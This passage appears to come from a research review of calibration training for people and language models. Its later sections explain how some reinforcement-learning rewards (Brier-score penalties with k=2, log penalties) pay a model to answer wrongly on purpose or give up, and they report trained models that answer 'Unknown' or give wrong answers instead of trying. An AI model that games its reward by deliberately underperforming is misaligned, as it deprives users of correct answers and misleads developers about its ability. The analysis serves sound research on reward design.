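Performance feedback reduced the students' overconfidence but did not improve their accuracy or discrimination. They became less overconfident by hardly ever using 0% or 100%, the two most common responses in the other groups, and most of their judgements fell between 30% and 70%. This mild form of blanket hedging left them overconfident by more than 10 points on the hard slides and made them slightly underconfident on the easy ones. Their Brier score on the hard slides improved from 0.293 to 0.259, but answering 50% every time would have given them a better score of 0.25.

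The benefit of the feedback was also uncertain. On the hard slides, overconfidence fell by 8 points, compared with 2 in the control group, a difference at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). On the easy slides, it fell by 6 points, compared with 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The experimenter had advised the students to avoid extremes, so they may simply have followed that advice.

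The lecture had almost the opposite effect. It raised accuracy by 14 points on the hard slides and 7 on the easy ones, but confidence rose even more, and overconfidence on the easy slides nearly tripled. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake. The handout presented the features of each period as firm rules, and the students knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much. People in the handwriting experiment had to work out rules for themselves from samples, so they may have had less reason to expect a large improvement.

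Stone and Opel conclude that good probability judgement takes two separate skills, knowing the subject and turning that knowledge into suitable numbers. They infer that the skills are separate because each kind of training improved one but not the other. They recommend teaching both, since lessons in a subject can leave people more overconfident.

Their discrimination index measures how well the stated probabilities separate works of the later period from works of the earlier one, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a student gives a 75% probability of the later period for half the slides and 25% for the other half, and is right three times out of four in both cases. The index is well above zero. But the student's confidence in the chosen answer is always 75%, so it cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. The lecture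 improved the students' knowledge of art, but the index does not measure whether they became better at recognizing their own mistakes.

### Can feedback improve discrimination?

A more direct approach is to give people feedback on their discrimination. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and gave different groups different kinds of feedback. According to Stone and Opel, those who got feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly because they became less overconfident, but their discrimination stayed the same. Those who got feedback on their discrimination did not improve on any measure. A forecaster can learn from a low discrimination score that their strong predictions fail about as often as their weak ones, but the score contains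 no information about football that would help them do better.

Calibration is easier to change. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, studied 153 business students who each made 52 college football forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence.

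Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found the reverse in a four-week experiment that gave people detailed statistics on how they had done in a similar test the week before. Discrimination improved, but not calibration. Stone and Opel argue that this was probably a result of the method. Participants had to produce answers themselves instead of choosing between two, and the researchers excluded the questions participants did not answer, more than a third of the total, which left few judgements per person. Feedback may also have made people more anxious about being evaluated, so that they used a wider variety of confidence ratings, which can raise a discrimination score by itself.

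The reason is how researchers calculate the usual score. They group a person's answers by stated confidence and measure how far each group's accuracy is from the person's overall accuracy. If someone with one right answer and one wrong answer states 60% confidence in both, the answers form a single group with 50% accuracy, the same as the overall figure, and the score is zero. If the person states 60% for one and 70% for the other, each answer forms its own group, with an accuracy of 0% or 100%, and the score is as high as it can be, even if the wrong answer had the higher confidence. This effect of chance nearly disappears when each group has many answers.

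This explanation is plausible, but Stone and Opel did not reanalyse the data to confirm it. The three experiments in which feedback on calibration left discrimination unchanged still outweigh the one exception. A small test set and finely graded confidence numbers could create the same illusion in evaluations of language models. AUROC is less prone to this problem, because random confidence numbers would give 0.5 on average.

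### Right-or-wrong feedback on single answers

Outcome feedback leaves people to work out how well calibrated they are. Its effect on confidence seems to depend on how surprising the feedback is. In an experiment by Arkes, Christensen, Lai and Blumer (1987), described by Stone and Opel and by Pulford and Colman, people began with five practice questions that looked easy but were quite hard. Half the participants then learned the correct answers. On the next 30 questions, participants who got no feedback were overconfident, while those who got feedback tended slightly towards underconfidence.

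Five surprising results were thus enough to remove people's overconfidence and make them slightly underconfident. Pulford and Colman describe this as overcompensation, although Stone and Opel call it only a slight trend. Feedback had less effect on people who already knew they were doing badly. But Stone and Opel also cite Stankov and Crawford (1997), who found that outcome feedback made people more overconfident on a vocabulary test. Stone and Opel presume that these people became more confident because they felt they were doing better than they were.

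Pulford and Colman found no effect at all in their own experiment. They asked 150 students 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, such as the flavour of Grand Marnier (orange). Each student got only hard, only medium or only easy questions, and half heard the correct answer after each one. Students who heard the answers had an average bias of −5.6 points and the others −3.3, a difference that was not significant. Difficulty mattered much more:

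| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28.5% | 21.0% | +7.5 |
| Medium | 48.0% | 57.5% | −9.5 |
| Easy | 67.6% | 79.0% | −11.4 |

On the hard questions, students were overconfident by 13 points in the first five questions and 18 in the next five. In the last ten they were almost perfectly calibrated, whether or not they had heard the answers. Pulford and Colman think people can tell for themselves when they are struggling, which would make the feedback unnecessary. With only five questions in each block, though, a few easier ones near the end could also have produced the drop in overconfidence.

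People in this experiment lowered their confidence when it was too high, but students with easy questions never corrected their underconfidence. Pulford and Colman suggest that these students may have suspected a trick, put their success down to luck, or preferred to look modest. If this asymmetry is common, people who have overcorrected may not recover just by seeing that their answers are right.

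### When lower confidence led to better answers

In all these experiments, feedback on confidence had little or no effect on accuracy. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, found a situation in which it helped. They suspected that overconfidence was one reason people ignore statistical tools that are better than their own judgement.

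Participants played a lawyer who had to predict whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real people from an American survey. Participants saw five facts about each juror, including age, political party and attendance at religious services, then gave an answer and their confidence in it. They did this for up to 120 jurors in a training round and 60 in a test round. They could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. Participants knew that the equation had been right for 77% of the people used to build it. It was right for 74% of new people.

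In the first experiment, with 114 students, outcome feedback during the training round did not reduce overconfidence in the test round. People who could use the equation looked at it for fewer than half of the jurors. Afterward, they greatly overestimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation.

In the second experiment, with 148 paid participants, some people also got calibration feedback after the training round. They saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, and had to say whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or about right. The feedback had no detectable effect. Overconfidence in the test round was about 6 points with it and 7 or 8 without it. Sieck and Arkes suspect that people decided the training round had been unusually tricky, or ignored the graphs.

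A different instruction in the same experiment had a larger effect. After every 40 jurors, the researchers asked some participants whether they had been right at least half of the time when they disagreed with the equation. In the test round, these participants looked at the equation for about 44% of the jurors, compared with 28% for the others. Their overconfidence did not fall, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Some of that improvement may have come from the equation, which showed a probability with each prediction.

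In the third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the calibration feedback harder to ignore. After seeing the graph, participants had to enter from memory their average confidence, their accuracy, and how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They could look at the graph again, but they could not continue until every entry was correct. The equation became available only in the test round. The table compares the 38 students who got this enhanced feedback with 37 who got none.

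| Test round | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Bias, in points | +10 | +6 |
| Jurors for whom they looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Answers that matched the equation | 78% | 87% |

Confidence was the same in both groups, and the gap narrowed because accuracy rose. To find out why, Sieck and Arkes ran a small check without the equation. In that check, the enhanced feedback lowered confidence from 75% to 71% and left accuracy about the same (56% without feedback and 58% with it). The feedback had made people less sure of themselves without making them better at judging jurors. When they had the equation, which was more accurate than they were, they used it more, which raised their accuracy and, probably, their confidence.

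Students with the enhanced feedback improved, but they would have done even better by copying the equation every time, and their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sieck and Arkes did not compare the ordinary and enhanced forms within one experiment. The third experiment differed from the second in other ways, such as giving no outcome feedback, so the extra questions may not be the only reason for the improvement. Still, the result shows how lower confidence can improve answers without any gain in skill. A language model could benefit in the same way if low confidence led it to search for information or check its work, but not if it could only report lower confidence.

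### Looking for reasons to doubt an answer

Koriat and colleagues reduced overconfidence without giving any feedback. They suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they already favour. In their first experiment, people answered ten questions as usual. For another ten, they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers before choosing one. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they were at least 90% confident in.

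In a second experiment, with 200 people, some participants had to give one reason in favour of their chosen answer, which did not improve their calibration. Others had to give one reason against it, and they became better calibrated. A third group gave one of each and improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Koriat and colleagues noticed that in this group, the reason against often just qualified the reason in favour.

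This method makes people examine each answer, which a report of being 15 points overconfident does not, so it could in principle lower confidence more where there is more reason for doubt. Accuracy did not fall and may have risen slightly. But the benefit has been difficult to reproduce. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1982 forecasting experiment that did not find it, and mention other researchers' unpublished failures to replicate it.

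Paying attention to confidence may improve accuracy more when people can learn between tests. Sieck and Arkes describe a 2001 study by Renner and Renner of introductory psychology students, who were overconfident about their quizzes. Students who received calibration training scored higher on later tests than those who did not, perhaps because they found out what they still had to study. Rating their confidence may also have made them think harder about their answers, and comparing trained with untrained students cannot separate that effect from the effect of the feedback.

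## A calibration course that made intelligence analysts less confident

Intelligence analysts estimate probabilities as part of their job but rarely get systematic feedback on how well they do it. Several companies sell calibration courses, which independent researchers have seldom tested. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested one such course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course lowered their confidence on two kinds of question. Their calibration improved on the kind where they had been severely overconfident, but worsened on the kind where they had already been underconfident.

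### What the course taught

The course, from the firm Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours online. It has six video modules and six tests, with 200 general-knowledge questions in total. Half are true-or-false statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", which trainees answer with a confidence between 50% and 100%. For the other half, trainees give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth.

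After each test, trainees saw the correct answers next to their own, and a report comparing their score with the score they would have had if they were well calibrated. They also saw the average results of earlier trainees. The course combined this outcome and performance feedback with two techniques for use on individual questions.

The first technique is the equivalent bet test. Suppose a trainee is 80% confident that a statement is true. They imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000, betting that their answer is right or spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If they prefer to bet on their answer, 80% is too low, and if they prefer the wheel, it is too high. They adjust the percentage until they have no preference. For a range, they test each end separately against a wheel that pays out 95% of the time, and adjust that end instead of the percentage.

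The other technique is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised for planning projects. Trainees assume their answer is wrong, explain why it might be, and then revise it. Unlike the equivalent bet test, which can raise or lower confidence, a premortem only gives people reasons to lower it.

### Opposite results on two tasks

Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts about a week before the course and again afterward, usually a day or two later. Each test had 20 true-or-false questions and 20 range questions, all about the populations of large cities. For example, analysts had to say whether New York had more people than Tokyo, or give a range for the population of Toronto. The researchers used results from an earlier experiment to make the two tests about equally hard.

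The paper shows the bias on each task only in a chart, but its printed averages and test statistics imply roughly these values:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges: required confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Ranges: share that contained the true population | 38% | 74% |
| Ranges: bias, in points | +52 | +16 |
| True or false: average confidence | 70% | 62% |
| True or false: accuracy | 80% | 76% |
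| True or false: bias, in points | −10 | −14 |

The change in bias was large for the ranges (d = 1.17) and smaller but statistically significant for the true-or-false questions (d = 0.37), where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The fall in true-or-false accuracy was not quite statistically significant (p = .052). Because accuracy fell, the change in bias on these questions understates the loss of confidence. If accuracy had stayed at 80%, the analysts would have ended up underconfident by 18 points.

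Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both tasks, and they call it fortuitous that the tasks differed. The course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only the range questions, and harmful if they had tested only the true-or-false questions. Averaging the two tasks is also misleading, because the average bias fell from 21 points to 1 even though the analysts were still about 15 points off in one direction or the other on each task.

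### Did the analysts get better at judging what they knew?

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts more doubtful without improving their monitoring, meaning their ability to tell how likely a particular answer is to be right. Better monitoring should have lowered their confidence on the ranges and raised it on the true-or-false questions, but their confidence fell on both.

They also point out that analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The correlation was −0.06 for the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and −0.10 for bias. If the course had taught a general skill of monitoring, gains on the two tasks should have been correlated. But the same reasoning counts against a general shift towards doubt. If some analysts had become much more doubtful than others, their bias should have fallen further on both tasks. Perhaps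 they learned two separate habits, giving wider ranges and stating lower percentages. The tests may also have been too short to show a link, since with 20 questions, luck alone can easily move a person's accuracy by 10 points from one test to the next.

The analysts rated their confidence in every true-or-false answer, so the researchers could have tested for better monitoring more directly by measuring discrimination before and after the course. The paper does not report discrimination, so the evidence against better monitoring is mostly the direction of the changes.

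The range questions can't show whether the course improved monitoring. The score doesn't reward narrow ranges, so analysts could improve just by making every range wider, and the course told them to start with extremely wide ones. One participant regularly gave populations above 10 billion, more than live on Earth, though leaving this person out did not change the results. There is also a small sign that monitoring was still poor after the course. The analysts' ranges were slightly less likely to contain the true population for cities they knew better, possibly because they gave narrower ranges for those cities. With good monitoring, those ranges would be narrower but contain the true population just as often.

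The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a second test, though that is unlikely to explain why the share of successful ranges nearly doubled. The true-or-false result is less certain. The bias changed by only about 4 points, and Kelly and Mandel did not preregister their analyses, so they could have chosen them after seeing the data. The gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction, also grew, but not significantly (p = .076). But a harder second test would not explain the result, since it would lower accuracy and make people look more overconfident.

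The course was also slanted toward correcting overconfidence. It warned trainees that they would probably be overconfident, and its tables showed two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. This slant, the premortem and the advice on wide ranges may together account for much of the shift. A course that gave equal weight to both errors might do better, as Kelly and Mandel suggest. Their result is evidence about one-sided training, which is common because most trainers assume that learners are overconfident.

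### Underconfidence in real intelligence reports

That assumption is doubtful for intelligence analysts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The unit's 15 analysts wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011 and gave each one a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. The probabilities were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, but they were on average about 8 points too close to 50%.

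The underconfidence was greater for hard forecasts than for easy ones, with medians of about 11 and 4 points, which is the opposite of the hard-easy effect. It was also greater when the subject mattered more to policy makers (7 points against 4). Mandel and Barnes think accountability explains both differences. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and a confident error on an important subject harms them. Kelly and Mandel likewise mention that analysts may state their conclusions less strongly to avoid blame.

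Few of the analysts' forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply refusing to commit themselves. Accountability remains only a possible explanation for their caution, because Mandel and Barnes did not vary or measure it. Managers reviewed every forecast, so some of the caution may have been theirs. Mandel and Barnes later examined a larger set of forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018) and again found underconfidence. They found no support for the idea that the forecasts were good mainly because the subjects were easy.

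In the training experiment, the analysts were underconfident by 10 points before the course began, even though no one would hold them responsible for wrong answers about cities such as Tokyo. Easy questions probably don't explain this, because untrained people would have been almost perfectly calibrated at 80% accuracy on the similar city questions that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used. The analysts may have brought a professional habit of caution with them.

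Security officials can be very overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90%, the statement was true less than 60% of the time. The officials answered a survey quickly and alone, whereas the Canadian analysts worked on reports that colleagues and managers then reviewed. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the studies cannot show which difference matters.

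Some of these officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Encouraging everyone to be more cautious helped here because nearly all of them were overconfident. The article cites Kelly and Mandel's course as another success that "significantly improved judgmental accuracy", but omits the true-or-false questions, on which accuracy fell.

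For the Canadian forecasts, Mandel and Barnes proposed the opposite correction, a fixed rule that makes probabilities more extreme, turning 60% into 75% and 75% into 90%. The rule reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 points to 4.6. They tested it on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The rule also turns 90% into 100%, and the log score gives a 100% forecast an infinite penalty if the event does not happen. They advise other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the rule.

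### Forecasting training that improved the forecasts too

The strongest evidence that short training can do more than lower confidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence. Its volunteers forecast events such as elections, resignations and military clashes. The team randomly assigned some of them to online training of an hour or less.

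*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of these forecasts. A forecast counted as correct if the person had thought the actual outcome the most likely one.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | +4.3 |
| Working alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | +2.0 |
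| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | +2.8 |
| In a team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | +0.7 |

Training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone. About a third of that improvement came from better forecasts and the rest from lower confidence. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training improved both calibration and discrimination in the first two years. They calculated discrimination separately for each person, so the chance effect that Stone and Opel described may have inflated their figures. But that effect cannot explain why trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years of the tournament, by between 6% and 12%, as Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *Developing expert political judgment*.

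Untrained forecasters also saw their Brier scores throughout the year, so feedback on results can't explain the difference between the groups. The training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to use statistical models where these existed. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which of the principles they had used. Those who cited comparisons with similar events made more accurate forecasts, though they chose when to use the principle and may have picked questions that suited it.

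*Bias, Information, Noise*, a statistical analysis of the tournament data, also found that much of the improvement came from reducing noise, the random inconsistency in people's judgements. Lowering everyone's confidence by the same amount would not reduce that noise.

The training materials warned against excess caution as well as overconfidence, which may have kept people from overcorrecting. But the forecasters started out overconfident, so the tournament doesn't show how the same training would affect people who are already too cautious. The football study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues has the same limitation. Their training used general questions and still improved students' Brier scores for football forecasts, but they call the result only a proof of concept.

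### Testing calibration training in both directions

Kelly and Mandel's study suggests a test for any calibration training, of people or language models. The trainer measures bias before and after training on two tasks, one where the learner starts out overconfident and one where it starts out underconfident. If training improves the learner's judgement of its own answers, confidence should fall on the first task and rise on the second. If confidence falls on both, the training has probably taught the learner to be less confident in general, even if average calibration has improved.

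The age-at-death questions that Michael and colleagues gave to language models would work well for this, because the models were 24 points overconfident on the one-year version and 12 points underconfident on the twenty-year version. Training that lowered confidence by 24 points on every answer would fix the one-year version but leave the models 36 points underconfident on the twenty-year version.

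A model could still pass by learning one correction for each version, without getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring AUROC separately within each task would reveal this. Developers can also avoid most of the weaknesses of the analyst study by keeping a copy of the model from before the training as a control and giving both copies the same thousands of questions that were not used in the training.

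## Rewards that pay a model for answering wrongly

Unlike the calibration course for intelligence analysts, which may have lowered their accuracy somewhat, a reward in reinforcement learning can accidentally give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The Brier score does this when it is the only reward, and adding a reward for correctness does not always help. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards have this flaw and tests them on three small models.

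### When giving up earns more than trying

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts k times the Brier penalty, where k sets how much calibration counts relative to correctness. If the model states a confidence of q, its total reward is 1 − k(1 − q)² for a right answer and −kq² for a wrong one.

Take a question that the model has a chance p of getting right, and suppose it is calibrated and states p. It earns 1 − k(1 − p)² with probability p, and −kp² with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is

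p[1 − k(1 − p)²] − (1 − p)kp² = p − kp(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p − kp(1 − p).

The alternative is to write something certain to be wrong and state 0%, which always earns 0.

With k = 1, the expected reward for a calibrated attempt is p − p + p² = p². This rises with p and is never below 0, the reward for giving up, so attempting the question is never worse than giving up. With k = 2, the expected reward is 2p² − p, or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model with a 25% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.125 for its best attempt, and would score higher with an answer that is certain to be wrong. For any k above 1, giving up has the higher expected reward when p is below 1 − 1/k.

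Using the Brier or log score alone as the reward is even worse. The table shows a calibrated model's expected reward at several values of p.

| Chance of being right | k = 1 | k = 2 | Brier score alone | Log score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.56 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | −0.19 | −0.56 |
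| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last two columns has the same values whether read from the top or the bottom. Both scores measure only how well confidence predicts the outcome, so a wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores as well as a correct answer given with 100% confidence. But the model can produce an answer that is certain to be wrong on any question, while it can reliably answer correctly only on questions it has mastered.

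### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays one amount for a right answer and another for a wrong one, where both amounts may depend on the stated confidence. They set three conditions for a safe reward:

- A right answer earns more at higher confidence, and a wrong answer earns less.
- Stating the true chance of being right gives the best expected reward, so the reward is a proper scoring rule.
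- Among calibrated answers, a higher chance of being right brings a higher expected reward.

They prove that the first condition follows from the second. The third matters because a model can always lower its own accuracy. A model with a 40% chance of being right can write gibberish half the time and state 20% confidence every time, which matches its new chance of being right. If the reward for doing this is higher than the reward for answering normally and stating 40%, training will teach the model to write gibberish.

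A proper scoring rule meets the third condition if and only if, when confidence is close to 0, it rewards a right answer at least as much as a wrong one. Checking there is enough because the difference between the two rewards only grows as confidence rises. At each confidence level, that difference equals the rate at which a calibrated model's expected reward increases with its chance of being right. With k = 1, the reward at zero confidence is 0 for both right and wrong answers. With k = 2, it is −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward isn't safe.

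A reward of 1 for correctness minus a log penalty fails this test whatever the penalty's weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. Damani and colleagues had already proved that the reward with k = 1 is safe and that one with a log penalty is not. A developer can still use the log penalty by setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues counted a stated 0% as about 0.5% and gave the penalty a weight of 0.19, just small enough to make the reward safe down to that minimum.

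### What the models learned

Damani and colleagues warned that models trained on calibration alone might deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence. According to Tan and colleagues, they had tried unsafe rewards but found no concrete evidence of this on practical datasets.

The newer experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The main test was a modified version of HotpotQA, which normally gives ten sources with each question, two of them relevant. The researchers removed two sources from each question. Easy questions kept both relevant sources, medium ones lost one, and hard ones lost both, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. They also used the original HotpotQA and two sets of math problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath. The model wrote eight answers to each question. The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation,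 which Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 67.4% | 42.4% |
| Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 67.1% | 0.0% |
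| Log penalty, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 66.6% | 43.3% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell proportionally most on the hard questions, where the model had least to gain from trying. The log penalty with weight 1 did more damage. This also fits the theory, because under that penalty giving up earns a higher reward than trying when the chance of being right is below 65%, compared with 50% for k = 2.

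In the last step of training with k = 2, the model answered one question with "W. Chump & Sons" all eight times, at 60% or 70% confidence. On another question, it gave answers like "Unknown" or "Not provided" all eight times, with 0% confidence. On a third, it gave six answers of this kind and twice wrongly answered "Hog", at 60% and 70% confidence. The researchers picked these questions as illustrations.

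The third question shows how training strengthens the habit. The six refusals earned 0, while the two guesses earned −0.72 and −0.98. The average was −0.21, so each refusal scored 0.21 above average and became more likely, while the guesses became less likely. Once all eight answers are refusals, they earn the same reward, so this part of the reward gives the model no signal to start guessing again.

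But k = 2 did almost no harm on BigMath, even on its hardest third. The model got 32% of those questions right, about the same as when it was rewarded only for correctness, even though 32% is well below the 50% above which trying raises the expected reward. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero with the same reward. Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work. BigMath may have contained enough easy problems to keep attempts worthwhile early in training. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B got 45% of the easiest third of BigMath right, but only 18% of the easiest third of DeepMath.

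Results also varied across the other models. On the modified HotpotQA, k = 2 lowered Gemma's accuracy on hard questions from 17% to 7%, but the log penalty with weight 1, which should have been more harmful, did no damage. Gemma was trained for only 60 steps, compared with 500 for Qwen2.5-3B. An unsafe reward therefore does not always cause this failure, and a developer who tests one on a single dataset may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

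### Better calibration scores, fewer right answers

Most of the usual measures would have made the unsafe reward look like an improvement. On the modified HotpotQA as a whole, Qwen2.5-3B scored as follows:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42% | 29% |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |

AUROC is also misleading here, even though it detects blanket hedging when a model answers every question. Each "Unknown" counts as a wrong answer with the lowest possible confidence, so it is very easy to distinguish from the right answers. A model can therefore raise its AUROC by answering "Unknown", without getting better at judging its real attempts. The average reward with k = 1, in the last row, does show the problem because it gives credit for correctness. Calculating AUROC only on questions the model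 tried to answer would also help.

Still, Qwen3-4B was more likely to abstain on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Tan and colleagues had another language model count its abstentions. On the hard questions, it abstained 6% of the time after training for correctness only and 53% of the time with k = 2. Out of every hundred responses, right answers fell from 21 to 14, but wrong ones fell from 73 to 34. Many users would accept that trade, especially where errors have serious consequences. But a developer who sets k = 2 to give calibration more weight also sets the threshold for abstaining at 50%, perhaps without realizing it. The result on DeepMath also shows that a model may stop answering altogether instead of abstaining only where it should.

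### Training the confidence and leaving the answers alone

Developers can train a model on a calibration score alone if the score doesn't affect which answers the model learns to give. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained Meta's Llama 3 8B this way on trivia questions. After the model wrote an answer, the researchers treated the question and answer as fixed text and had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They used the log score to reward only that number, and clipped extreme confidence values so that a confident error could not bring an infinite penalty.

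In this set-up, the model gains nothing by writing "Unknown", because training does not use the reward to make the words of an answer more or less likely. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of 3 out of 10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report much better calibration, including on questions unlike those in the training.

Separating the two steps removes the incentive to answer wrongly. They also say it ensures that the training does not affect correctness, which is a little too strong, because the same network writes the answers and the confidence, and adjusting it for one can change the other. Only a comparison of accuracy before and after training can show that the answers have stayed as good. The method also gives up any chance of improving the answers, whereas Tan and colleagues wanted one reward to train both the answers and the confidence.

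### How uneven penalties lead to overcorrection

A safe reward can still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues compare rewards by how much expected reward a model loses when its confidence is wrong. With k = 1, the loss is the square of the error, so it is the same for overconfidence and underconfidence. They order other safe rewards from those that penalize underconfidence more to those that penalize overconfidence more.

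The Brier-log hybrid is at one end of the range. It gives a reward of q for a right answer at confidence q and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It resembles half the k = 1 reward at low confidence and the log score at high confidence. The ordinary reward for correctness, which doesn't penalize poor calibration, is at the other end. Two adjustable families of rewards, called Overconfidence and Underconfidence, lie between them, and a number sets how uneven they are.

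The table shows the penalty for stating 90% or 30% confidence instead of 60% when a model is right 60% of the time. The last three columns give the bias of Qwen2.5-3B after training, in points, where positive figures mean overconfidence.

| Reward | Cost of 90% | Cost of 30% | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +32 | +57 | +55 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
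| k = 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | +2 | −1 | +6 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −4 | −4 | +6 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.25 | 0.08 | +1 | −3 | +5 |

When the true chance of being right is 60%, the hybrid penalizes stating 90% more than three times as much as stating 30%, although both are 30 points off. Tan and colleagues argue that a model unsure of its true chance should therefore state a lower confidence. But being unsure of the chance is not enough reason to understate it, because these are all proper scoring rules. A model that thinks its chance could equally well be 50% or 70% still does best by stating 60%.

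Penalizing overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence can make a model underconfident when its stated confidence is imprecise. Suppose a model's stated confidence always lands 20 points above or below the level it aims for, with equal probability. If its true chance of being correct is 60%, it maximizes the k = 1 reward by aiming for 60%. But it maximizes the hybrid reward by aiming for about 52%, because landing too high loses more reward than landing too low. Its average confidence is then about 8 points below its accuracy. A model that stated its confidence precisely would have no reason to be underconfident under the hybrid.

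In the experiments, this effect was small. Replacing the correctness reward with any of the others in the table removed most of the overconfidence, and the results for those other rewards differed by only a few points. Their order was also unreliable. With Gemma on the modified HotpotQA, k = 1 gave the most underconfidence, at 6 points, although its penalty is even.

After training with k = 1 on BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B also had an average bias near zero, but it was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of the problems and overconfident by 19 points on the hardest third. This is the hard-easy effect again. Lucky guesses by Qwen2.5-3B cannot have created it, because the researchers sorted the problems by how often a different model solved them.

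In three runs on the modified HotpotQA, average confidence got stuck at about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. A developer who saw only the average confidence could easily mistake this for severe underconfidence. In one example, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source, which it did, and then gave its confidence as 10. Tan and colleagues think it had mistaken the scale of 0 to 100 for one of 0 to 10, and that training reinforced the mistake because low numbers earned more reward while the model was overconfident. That reinforcement cannot explain one of the three runs, which rewarded only correctness and so gave the same reward for any valid number. The problem mostly disappeared when they ran the training again.

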